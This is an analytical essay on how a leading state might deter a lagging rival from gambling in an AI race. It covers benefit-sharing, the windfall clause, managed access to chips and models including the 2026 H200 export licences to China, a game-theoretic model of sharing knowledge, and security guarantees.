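*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapts Eisenhower's idea most directly. Cullen O'Keefe, who also co-wrote the windfall clause, proposes that the United States and its democratic allies make three linked commitments: to regulate their own most advanced AI systems, share the benefits with other members, and stop countries outside the group from undermining either effort. Members might receive cheaper access to AI models, computing capacity or cash. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and software, much as a country that violates nuclear agreements can lose its supply of reactor fuel.

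O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme could let a country leave and keep what it had received, such as chips or a copy of an AI model. India did something similar with its reactor and training. He also acknowledges that ordinary businesses have far more uses for AI chips than for highly enriched uranium, so restrictions on chips would be harder to justify and enforce.

O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join the group, and says the scheme would be seriously weakened if China developed its own supply of chips and was not admitted. The threat of expulsion works only on countries that need what the group supplies. A laggard close enough to gamble is likely to have its own chips and models, so influencing it would take a bigger benefit.

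In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) draws on the NPT for a plan to limit autonomous weapons. A few powerful states would be allowed to develop them and would have an interest in stopping others from doing so. The other states would receive security guarantees in return for holding back. Trager thinks this is more realistic than a complete ban, because arms control rarely succeeds when it limits the most powerful states. But the plan would settle a race between great powers only if it allowed all of them to develop the weapons, because a laggard would resist being left out.

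In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, compares his proposal to Atoms for Peace. He suggests that a coalition of democracies, which he calls an entente, use its control of the chip supply to gain a clear lead in AI and turn that lead into military superiority. The coalition would share the benefits of AI with a growing number of countries that supported its aims. Its strongest opponents would become isolated until they were better off giving up the contest and accepting the same offer. Current Affairs, an American political magazine, criticises the entente idea for dividing the world too simply into good democracies and bad autocracies.

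The order of events is also a problem. Amodei's coalition would pressure the laggard first and make an attractive offer only later, when the laggard had little chance of winning. In the meantime, the laggard would see its rival growing stronger and its own prospects after defeat getting worse. It would be most tempted to gamble then, if it still had a system that might work. Atoms for Peace avoided that danger because most of the countries it helped were not in the race. A coalition that wanted to reassure a close rival would have to tell it early what it would receive for holding back, while it could still choose to race.

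## Sharing the income and services that advanced AI yields

A leader could promise early on to give a laggard a share of whatever advanced AI earns or makes possible. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines benefit-sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. The report, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, groups the proposals by what is shared.

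| What changes hands | Examples | What it does best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Computing power, data, training for engineers | Helps countries develop AI of their own | Could spread dangerous capabilities |
| Access to finished systems | Lower prices in poorer countries, export loans | Brings useful services to people quickly | Leaves users dependent on the supplier |
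| Money | Company donations, shares in AI companies, a global fund | Lets recipients choose what they need | Hard to arrange, and gives recipients little say over AI |

Some supporters of these proposals want poorer countries to grow faster. Others want those countries to control their own technology, which is a reason to share resources. Governments with leading AI companies may be looking for allies, customers or support for their safety rules. In a summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis also mention that a race might become less dangerous if losing it seemed less bad, a geopolitical motive that applies directly to a state that has fallen behind.

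### Fairness and rivalry

Most proposals aim to help poorer countries, and for good reason. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and Dennis and colleagues cite a United Nations projection that 590 million still will in 2030 if progress continues at its current rate. But a scheme could help all of these people without affecting a race between two powerful states.

A fund for all developing countries could include China, a state that is racing to develop advanced AI, although the donors might well decide to leave it out. The report counts a country as low- or middle-income if its yearly income per person was 14,005 dollars or less in 2023, and China was just under that line. The report also names China and the United States as the main countries developing the most advanced AI.

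Sharing has also become a way to compete. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) compares it to foreign aid, with the United States and China each trying to win over countries that must choose a supplier. This competition could make a laggard more desperate, because if it loses and the leader shares its technology with everyone else, it will fall behind its neighbours as well as the leader.

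A laggard would have reason to ask for more than a promise to share, because earlier promises of this kind have a poor record. Wiaterek and Snoeij point out that countries that provide genetic material for medical research usually do not get a fair share of the resulting products, such as those used in pandemics. Governments also promised to explore space for the benefit of all humankind, but poorer countries have gained little from it.

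### The windfall clause

The windfall clause, under which companies pledge to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI, is one of the few proposals with specific rates. In a 2020 example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a company donates nothing from profits up to 0.1 percent of world output. It donates 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent of those above 10 percent.

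World output is somewhat more than 100 trillion dollars a year, but the table uses 100 trillion to keep the arithmetic simple. The last column shows what a country with 17 percent of the world's people, roughly China's share, would receive if the donations were divided equally among everyone.

| Company's yearly profit | Donation | Share of profit donated | Received by a country with 17% of the world's people |
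|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $1 billion | 0.5% | $0.2 billion |
| $2 trillion | $209 billion | 10% | $36 billion |
| $20 trillion | $6.8 trillion | 34% | $1.2 trillion |

Companies might sign because the promise has a low expected cost while no one knows who will win. A company that estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of earning $2 trillion in a given year has an expected donation of about $209 million for that year, and signing may earn it goodwill immediately.

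The same payment looks small to a rival government. In the middle row, the laggard receives less than 2 percent of the winner's profit. Even at the top rate, it could never receive more than 8.5 percent (17 percent of one half). In the worked example, the leader had to pay a cautious loser 15.8 percent of the value of winning, or 42.9 percent if it paid any loser, cautious or not. The comparison is rough and probably makes the clause look more generous than it is, since a government that wins the race expects to gain much more than a company's profits.

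The clause also binds a company rather than its government. The government could tax the profits away, take over the company or forbid it to send money to a rival. The company could reduce what it owes by spending its income on new data centres instead of reporting it as profit. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause to serve the common good, and these limits don't mean it fails at that, but it would do little to reassure a state that fears another state.

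### Benefits in exchange for restraint

A leader can also offer benefits in exchange for something it wants, which is known as strategic benefit-sharing. It might offer money, new medicines, or a specialised AI system that detects epidemics or protects computer networks if the laggard stops some dangerous work. Dennis and colleagues similarly propose linking access to benefits to compliance with safety rules.

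To persuade a state to give up its own advanced AI programme, the leader might have to share power as well as benefits, for example by giving the other state a vote on when to deploy new systems. The two overlap, because a very large investment that the leader can't take back also makes the recipient more powerful.

The Marshall Plan, under which the United States gave Western Europe about 13 billion dollars after the Second World War, shows that a powerful country can gain by being generous, but also that such generosity has limits with a rival. The offer was formally open to the Soviet Union, though American officials did not expect it to accept. In July 1947 Molotov, Stalin's foreign minister, walked out of the Paris talks, objecting that a joint programme would interfere in countries' economies. Moscow then pressed Poland and Czechoslovakia to stay out. The Soviet Union badly needed the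 money after the war, but it cared more about keeping control of Eastern Europe.

Whether a benefit-sharing scheme would discourage a losing state from gambling depends on who receives the benefit, what would take it away, and how large it is compared with the state's expected loss.

| Scheme | Would the laggard receive it? | Would a gamble forfeit it? | Would it survive a disaster? | Size beside the loss |
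|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Perhaps, as one country among many | No | Probably not, since profits would collapse | Small |
| Fund for poorer countries | Only if donors included it | Usually not | Future payments would probably stop | Small |
| Training and technical knowledge | Possibly | No, once it has learned them | Mostly yes | Possibly large, but useful for racing |
| Shares in the leader's AI companies | Yes, if the leader allowed it | Only if the terms said so | They would lose most of their value | Possibly large |
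| Benefits traded for restraint | Yes | Yes, if the leader could detect the gamble | Depends on the benefit | Whatever the two sides agree |

Shares in AI companies deserve more attention than they have received. Clare and colleagues mention an "AI Growth Bond", which would buy such shares and distribute the dividends internationally. A similar arrangement could give a laggard a stake in the leader's success. With the worked example's numbers, a stake of about 16 percent would be enough to deter the laggard from gambling if it lost the stake by doing so. If it kept the stake either way, it would need about 43 percent, which no leader is likely to accept.

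The leader could hold the rival's shares in its own country and freeze them if the rival gambles. Western governments froze about 300 billion dollars of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. But that example would make a rival reluctant to let the leader hold its shares.

Some benefits will spread without any agreement. According to Clare and colleagues, people in more than 150 countries have downloaded openly released AI models hundreds of millions of times, and the prices of advanced models are falling quickly. This may make losing less frightening, but a leader can't make these benefits conditional by threatening to withdraw services that anyone can buy or copy.

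### What money does not replace

The main objection to all these schemes is that a state may fear domination more than poverty, or care more about its rank than its wealth. A yearly payment will do little to reassure a government that expects its rival to dictate its foreign policy, or even remove it from power. Goemans and Fey's work suggests that even an offer that would make the country rich may not persuade its rulers.

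The political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed the concern with rank as a formula in 1988:

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Here *U* is how satisfied a state is with an outcome, *V* is what it receives and *W* is what its rival receives. *k* measures how much the state minds being behind, or enjoys being ahead. When *k* is 0, the state cares only about what it receives.

If *k* is 1, the laggard in the worked example values victory at 200, because it gains 100 and is also 100 ahead. It values defeat at −100. A disaster leaves both sides with nothing and no gap between them, so the laggard values it at 0 and prefers it to defeat.

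How much the leader would have to pay to stop this laggard from gambling depends on whether the payment narrows the gap the laggard cares about. In every row below, the leader pays the loser only if the loser was cautious.

| What the laggard cares about | Smallest payment that stops the gamble |
|---|---|
| Only what it receives itself | 15.8 |
| Also its rank in wealth, when the leader pays from its own share | 22.8 |
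| Also its rank in wealth, when the benefit costs the leader nothing | 34.2 |
| Also its rank in military power, which the payment does not change | 68.4 |

Money from the leader's own share narrows the gap between the two states because the laggard gains what the leader gives up. An AI service of equal value that the leader can copy almost for free narrows the gap less, because the leader gives up almost nothing. The benefits that are easiest for a leader to give may therefore do less to satisfy a proud rival. In the worked example, the required payment rises to 68.4 if the laggard cares about military rank, but the leader would pay no more than 36.8 unless it feared the disaster itself.

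A conditional benefit can worsen a laggard's fear of domination. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use benefit-sharing to pressure weaker ones. The leader's ability to withdraw a benefit discourages the gamble, but it also lets the leader make other demands later. A laggard would want the agreement to define exactly when the leader may withdraw the benefit and to rule out withdrawal for any other reason.

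Accepting a payment for the loser could also be humiliating, because a government would have to admit that it expected to lose. A mutual pledge to share the winner's gains avoids this, because each side can tell its own public that it expects to be the one paying.

### What money does replace

Some of the things states fear about losing the AI race are economic. A losing state's companies might lose customers to cheaper foreign competitors run largely by AI, leaving its government with less tax revenue and more unemployed people to support. Shared income and services could make up for much of this, which might matter a great deal to a government that depends on economic growth to stay popular.

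The leader also does not have to compensate the laggard for everything. Suppose that, in the worked example, 60 of the gap of 100 between defeat and victory comes from the fear of domination, and 40 from economic losses that money can repair. The conditional payment of 15.8 is well within the 40, but the unconditional payment of 42.9 exceeds it, so an unconditional payment could not stop the gamble by itself even if the leader were willing to make it.

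Benefit-sharing might therefore work on a laggard that mostly fears becoming poor, and it might help somewhat when the fears are mixed. It is unlikely to work on a government that would prefer shared ruin to its rival's victory. Every laggard has a reason to exaggerate its fears to get a better offer, so the leader may not know which kind it faces.

Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued in 1991 that states worry about a rival's gains mainly when the rival could turn them into military force against them. If he is right, part of a state's apparent concern for rank is concern for safety, and a laggard that felt safe from attack would value money more. But one that feared attack could spend the money on weapons, which is one reason a leader may refuse to pay it.

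### Strengthening a rival

The leader's objection is most serious when the benefit arrives before the race is over. Suppose early payments let the laggard buy more computing power, raising its chance of winning by gambling from 20 to 30 percent while the chance of disaster stays at 20 percent. The gamble is now worth 30 to the laggard, and caution is still worth 5. To make caution worth as much as the gamble, the leader has to promise a cautious loser 26.3 instead of 15.8, on top of the early payments.

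A payment after the race avoids this problem, because the laggard can't use it to catch up. But the laggard then has to trust a rival that has already won. As a compromise, the leader could share a small part of the benefit early, to show good faith, and the rest later.

The form of the benefit also matters, because medicines and better harvest forecasts are harder to turn into weapons than cash or engineering knowledge. Even these carry some risk, since a government that saves money on hospitals can spend more on its army or its AI laboratories. Dennis and colleagues expect such strategic concerns to make leading states reluctant to share, and warn that some forms of sharing could intensify the competition.

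If the leader refuses to strengthen its rival, the rival may gamble. In the original example, the laggard's caution is worth 35 to the leader, so the leader could lose some of its advantage and still come out ahead. But a leader has no reason to offer anything if it would rather take a 20 percent risk of disaster than see its rival grow at all.

### What governments have offered

The United States and China held a dialogue on AI as part of their trade negotiations for the first time in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The United States described the dialogue as covering "risks and benefits", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"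 dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the two sides will exchange views on those benefits, which falls far short of sharing them.

President Trump rejected closer cooperation almost immediately. On 26 September he told reporters that he would rather not combine the two countries' efforts, because the United States was far ahead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Two weeks earlier, he had said that winning the race would itself help address the technology's risks (ABC11, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). That argument accounts for danger from the leader's own systems or from losing, but not for what a rival might do when it sees that it is about to lose.

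Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reports. A leader most needs to reassure a close rival, but McGuire thinks closeness makes cooperation harder.

The plans for November were modest. In a speech on the 10th, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as well as warnings about incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing methods would benefit a state that is behind, but their effect on its incentive to gamble is mixed, because a state that makes its system a little safer may become more willing to deploy it.

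Less than a week later, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and China threatened to retaliate, as The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump also said that both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards. When asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's Czech news report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

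A Bulgarian newspaper report on the meeting, 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп*, goes further than other accounts, saying that Trump called for the two countries to expand their cooperation on AI, farm products and energy, but it gives no details. But after the trip, Bessent argued that American laboratories need to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

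The summit was separate from the two governments' AI dialogue, whose next session they set for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. As of 24 November, the governments had announced no plan to share AI income or services with each other.

China has asked for influence over the rules for AI. In September its foreign ministry said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In July Xi had announced a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Xiong's *Riding the wave of innovation* (2026) calls a public good for improving global governance. Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation". China's public position may be partly a bid for support from other countries, but if it reflects what Beijing wants, the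 United States would have to give China some say in how the world uses AI as well as a share of American AI profits.

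## Managed access to chips, computing power and models

A leader could also give the laggard managed access to chips, computing power or AI models. This could reassure a government that expects defeat to leave its factories, hospitals and laboratories without advanced AI. It may also cost the leader little, because its companies can charge for what they supply. But a laggard that decided to gamble after all could use the same chips and models to improve its chances.

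### How much control the supplier keeps

Companies train an advanced model by running thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months. This produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. The supplier's control depends on whether it hands over the chips, the weights or neither.

| Form of access | What the laggard gains | What the supplier can withdraw | Help to a later gamble |
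|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over a network | The model's work, without the model | All future use | Small |
| Rented computing power | The means to train and run its own models | All future use, but not models already trained | Moderate |
| Chips with built-in limits | Its own chips, for permitted uses | New deliveries, and perhaps the use of chips already sold | Moderate, or large if engineers defeat the limits |
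| Chips sold outright | Full control of its own data centres | New deliveries, spare parts and support | Large |
| Published model weights | A copy to run, study and change | Nothing | Depends on how close the model is to the leader's best |

When a company offers a model over a network, the weights stay on its own machines and customers send requests. The company can refuse dangerous requests, limit how many each customer sends and close an account within minutes. The laggard gets a useful tool but learns little about how to build one, although it can train its own models on the answers. It also has to send its data to a rival's computers, so its government would be unlikely to use the service for anything secret.

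A customer that rents computing power trains and runs its own models on chips that someone else owns. The owner knows how much computing power the customer uses but may not know what the customer uses it for. If the owner ends the lease, the customer loses access to the chips but keeps any models it has already trained.

Chips with built-in limits sit in the buyer's own buildings. The simplest limit is a low speed. Suppliers could also design chips that cannot link with thousands of others for a large training run, or that stop working unless the supplier renews a digital permit every few months. States might use similar hardware to verify a treaty. Skilled engineers may find ways around such limits, and the buyer will worry that a rival supplying its chips could switch them off in a crisis.

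A supplier that sells ordinary chips outright can withhold only later deliveries and support. This still gives it some influence over the buyer, since chips fall behind newer ones within a few years. It has no such influence over users of model weights that anyone can download and copy.

### Old discoveries in exchange for restraint

A leader might also share knowledge, which it can never take back. The working paper by Stafford and Trager models this as a race between two states to reach "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation for good. Knowledge comes in separate discoveries, and the leader starts a certain number ahead. Nobody knows how many more discoveries the breakthrough will take. The game proceeds in periods:

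1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν. It also has a separate probability φ of causing a failure, such as an accident or a tool that criminals misuse. A failure costs both states λ, whoever caused it.
3. Each discovery that goes beyond what either state knew has a probability θ of being the breakthrough, which ends the race.
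4. If the race continues, the state that is ahead decides how many of its discoveries to share.

A discovery is worth α in every later period. If both states have it, each gets α/2, and if only one has it, that state gets all of α. After the breakthrough, the winner gains τ in each period and the other state loses κ. Both states value a payoff in the next period at δ times its worth today. A state that receives a discovery from its rival can use it without risk of failure, because the rival has already tested it.

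Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final discovery and wins. If the leader ever fails to share, or the laggard does research, both race from then on.

The laggard learns almost as fast as it would by doing its own research, but pays nothing. The leader no longer has to fear that the laggard will overtake it. Both states suffer fewer failures because only one is experimenting.

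In the paper's main example, ν is 0.4, θ is 0.1, α is 0.9 and δ is 0.95. Each state's research causes failures that reduce both sides' payoffs by an average of 0.25 per period. The winner gains 1 per period and the defeated state loses 4, so the laggard has much to fear from defeat. Stafford and Trager find that both states keep the bargain when the gap is two discoveries. The laggard breaks it when the gap is one, and the leader breaks it when the gap is three or more.

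| Gap in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning an open race | Laggard's gain from keeping the bargain | Leader's gain from keeping the bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 |

The gains are present values, in units of one period's research cost. At a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give it up for a steady supply of old discoveries. The leader gains 0.45 per period by keeping a discovery to itself, a present value of 9 whatever the gap. Withholding would set off a race, but the leader loses less from that race as the gap grows, because the laggard is less likely to win. At a gap of three, the leader gains more from withholding a discovery than it loses from the race.

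At a gap of two, the leader is only 0.8 better off if it shares a discovery it values at 9, so a small misjudgement of the laggard's progress could end the deal. Governments also have no way to count discoveries as they are counted in the model.

A greater loss from defeat can make the bargain easier to keep. If the defeated state's loss per period, κ, is 1 instead of 4, the laggard cooperates at any gap, but the leader no longer fears defeat enough to share anything. The model uses the same κ for both states, whereas a promise to the laggard would leave the leader's fear of defeat unchanged. If κ fell to 1 for the laggard alone, and the leader gave up little to bring this about, both sides would keep the bargain at a gap of one as well as two. Reassurance and technology-sharing could therefore support each other.

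The result also depends on how useful ordinary discoveries are. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without any offer. If they are worth a great deal, the leader will not share them, the laggard will not stop looking for them, and the two states race however large the gap is.

### Why knowledge can succeed where cash fails

A single large cash payment in advance from the leader would not keep the laggard out of the race, since the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Regular payments would give it a reason to wait, but it would learn nothing while the leader moved further ahead. In the example, a laggard two discoveries behind has a 24 percent chance of winning if the race resumes. After the leader has made five more discoveries, that chance falls to about 4 percent, and the leader has much less reason to keep paying.

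A laggard that can see this coming will race before the payments stop. The leader expects that and stops paying sooner, which gives the laggard a reason to race even sooner. In some versions of the model, this continues back to the start, and the two states never make a deal. Stafford and Trager find that this happens when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far off. When discoveries come slowly, regular payments can work, and in some cases only payments do.

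Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because the gap between leader and laggard stays the same. The laggard remains as able to resume racing as it was when the sharing began, so the leader has just as much reason to keep sharing and the laggard does not have to trust the leader's goodwill.

The bargain can sometimes survive without inspections. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving discoveries. Cheating may not be worthwhile if the breakthrough is likely to take a long time or if failures are damaging, since a failure would reveal the secret research. In another, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares one discovery at fixed intervals. That arrangement can collapse even when the leader is honest, because the laggard cannot tell whether the leader has had bad luck and has nothing left to share or is cheating.

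Stafford and Trager mention use of a model over a network as another benefit the leader could offer, but they do not analyse it. It would probably work more like cash, because the laggard would fall further behind in its own ability to build AI. The leader therefore faces a trade-off. If it offers access that it can easily withdraw, the laggard has a reason to behave but no protection if the leader breaks its word. Sharing knowledge instead holds the leader to its word, but it also leaves the laggard able to gamble.

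The model leaves out two parts of the problem. In it, both states survive any failure, and a hurried breakthrough is no more dangerous than a careful one. The game also ends with the breakthrough, after which the loser bears κ for ever. The bargain makes waiting worthwhile for the laggard, but it does not guarantee the laggard's safety if it loses.

### American chips for China

The United States has tried a partial version of managed access with China. In 2022 it began restricting sales of advanced AI chips there. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the American government taking 25 percent. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The offer therefore somewhat resembles sharing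 an older discovery, except that the buyer does not learn how to make the chips.

Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025) reports that Trump's stated aim was to keep American firms ahead by cutting demand for Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes the policy as a shift from denial to managed access, which officials hoped would slow China's drive for chip independence.

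The terms came into force on 15 January 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse an export licence, and they now judge each application separately if the exporter meets these conditions:

- The chip's performance is below a set ceiling, which admits the H200 and similar chips.
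- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau are no more than half of those to customers in the United States.
- The exports do not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests samples from each shipment.
- The buyer screens its own customers and prevents unauthorised remote use, and the exporter lists remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

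Existing bans on military users also continued to apply. The conditions covered who could use the chips and how many China could buy, but they did not require the buyer to develop AI safely. A Chinese company could follow them all and still deploy an untested system. The licences were therefore not the kind of conditional benefit that might prevent a gamble.

Nvidia's top lawyer told members of Congress that Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese buyers suggested changes to the proposed licence conditions in early 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). It is unclear whether officials accepted any of the changes. A laggard is more likely to value access on terms it has helped to write, though critics in Washington saw letting the buyers comment as weakness.

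### Beijing's response

By May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The committee later published figures showing that between December and May, companies had asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and the department had approved 879,000, about a quarter.

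China's own government held back many of the sales. As early as December 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks said China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Companies with licences pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Chinese officials wanted companies to buy domestic chips. They reportedly also feared hidden vulnerabilities, because each H200 had to pass through the United States so that the US government could collect its 25 percent. This requirement, which was meant to give the leader control, made the chips less attractive to the laggard.

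Nvidia's chip sales to China rose in the autumn. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200 product family in the quarter ending 25 October, and that several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s. About 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into mainland China.

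On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. It gave no reason, but it was under heavy political pressure over its dealings with Chinese customers. Its sales forecast for the following months included no such shipments.

The American government had announced a rule on rented computing power the day before. Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold, given in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), equals about 570 chips at the January ceiling. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to Chinese companies.

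This affected far more of China's computing power than the H200 sales did. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Chinese companies rented 24 percent of their AI computing power abroad and got another 22 percent from smuggled Nvidia chips. It also reports that the AI company Zhipu had not released a model planned for November and might not until 2027. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that Tencent, another large Chinese developer, warned that a future generation of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop.

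The episode shows that a leader can withdraw access within days and that the laggard feels the loss. But the United States acted to close a gap in its earlier restrictions, not because China had taken some new risk with AI safety. If the laggard can lose access however carefully it behaves, it gains less by being careful.

### Something to lose and something to gamble with

Access affects the laggard's choice in two opposite ways, because it gives the laggard something to lose but also makes a gamble more likely to succeed. In the worked example, victory is worth 100 to the laggard, and without an offer the gamble is worth 15 more than caution. Suppose that access is worth *b* to a cautious laggard and that a laggard that gambles expects to keep a share *k* of that benefit. Suppose also that access adds *x* percentage points to the gamble's chance of winning. The laggard then stays cautious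 if:

*b*(1 − *k*) ≥ 15 + *x*

The values of *k* and *x* in the table are guesses, chosen only to show how the forms of access might compare.

| Form of access | Share kept after a gamble (*k*) | Added chance of winning (*x*) | Smallest benefit that stops the gamble (*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over a network | 0% | 1 | 16 |
| Rented computing power | 0% | 4 | 19 |
| Chips with built-in limits | 20% | 5 | 25 |
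| Chips sold outright | 60% | 9 | 60 |
| Published model weights | 80% | 5 | 100 |

On these guesses, chips sold outright would have to be worth more than half as much as victory. Published weights are even less effective, because the laggard loses them only if a disaster leaves it unable to use them. A network service or a lease needs to provide far less value. However, a government that must send its secrets to a rival's computers may value a network service at less than 16.

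The H200 sales probably gave China much less to lose than their price suggests. Chinese companies paid for the chips, so they gained only the chips' value to them minus the price, compared with the next best option. That option is poor now. According to The Straits Times, China's largest chipmaker is at 98 percent of capacity, and some buyers of the latest domestic chips face a wait of more than a year. As Chinese production improves, the threat to withhold American chips will weaken.

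Some evidence suggests that access has helped China catch up. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that an analysis of the published weights of leading Chinese models found numerical patterns that suggest their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. If the analysis is right, smuggled or rented chips have raised China's chances in the race while giving the United States no say over how China uses them. Even licensed sales are hard to police. Khaleej Times reports that a Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s in October despite being on an American blacklist.

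A leader could provide its newest systems over a network, for uses such as medicine or weather forecasting that would do little to help the laggard gamble, and also share enough older knowledge for the laggard to stay competitive. The laggard would then have access to the newest systems to lose, and the leader would have a reason to keep its word because its rival could still compete. The leader would have to accept a rival that never fell hopelessly behind, which is the opposite of what American policy has aimed for.

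### Dependence as a reason to race

A lagging state may also see access as a trap. The American government said publicly that it hoped to reduce demand for Chinese chips, so China had good reason to think that each purchase would delay its own chip industry and give the United States more leverage over it. China restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, even though its companies were short of computing power, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

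The November rule strengthened this view. China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). An unnamed scholar who advises the government on AI told The Straits Times that he saw the restrictions as a "window period to grow ourselves". Official statements like these are partly for show, but Beijing had already sacrificed computing power by turning away hundreds of thousands of chips.

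Dependence on the leader can cancel most of the value of its offer. Suppose access would make a defeated laggard better off by 20, more than the 15.8 that the leader needs to promise in the worked example. But the laggard thinks there is an even chance that the leader will one day cut it off. By then it would have let its own industry decline, so it would be 15 worse off than if it had never accepted. On average the offer is worth only 2.5 (half of 20 minus half of 15), which is less than 15.8, so the laggard still gambles.

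A sudden cut-off could even lead the laggard to gamble sooner. The leader would have no benefit left to withdraw, but the laggard would still have, for a while, the chips and models it had already obtained. Its chance of winning would likely shrink as they aged, giving it a reason to act at once.

Japan faced a similar choice in 1941. It bought most of its oil from the United States, and when Washington cut off the supply that summer, Japan had reserves for perhaps two years. Its leaders decided to attack while they still had fuel, although many doubted they could win a long war. The embargo was a response to Japanese expansion. Japan could have ended it by giving up much of what it had conquered, but its leaders considered that worse than the risk of war. The lesson for a leading state that supplies a laggard is to set clear terms for restoring normal supply, and to make those terms easier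 to accept than the gamble.

A laggard has less to fear from relying on the leader's chips if it can answer a cut-off by withholding something the leader needs. China supplies many of the minerals that American industry needs, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire late in November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard's ability to resume racing protects it similarly, but a ban on mineral exports would put pressure on the leader without adding to the danger from untested AI.

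## Security guarantees for the side that loses

AI chips and a share of the profits do little for a government that expects its rival to attack or overthrow it. That fear could be reasonable if the rival had much stronger AI, which might let it find missile submarines and mobile launchers that are very hard to find today, break into military networks, turn a population against its rulers, or direct huge numbers of cheap drones.

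A winner could promise not to use its power in these ways. Such a promise is a negative guarantee, while a promise to defend the losing state is a positive one.

| What the laggard fears | Promise that would address it | Kind | What the laggard could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Not to extract concessions by threatening force or cutting off trade | Negative | Little, until a demand arrives |
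| Loss of its nuclear deterrent | Not to use AI to find, disable or block its nuclear forces | Negative | Missile defences, but not software |
| Interference with its government | Not to fund its opponents, manipulate its public or pursue its rulers | Negative | Very little, since interference is usually secret |
| Conquest by the leader | Not to attack, and to respect its borders | Negative | Troops and bases |
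| Attack by another country while it is weak | To defend it | Positive | Joint plans and stationed troops |

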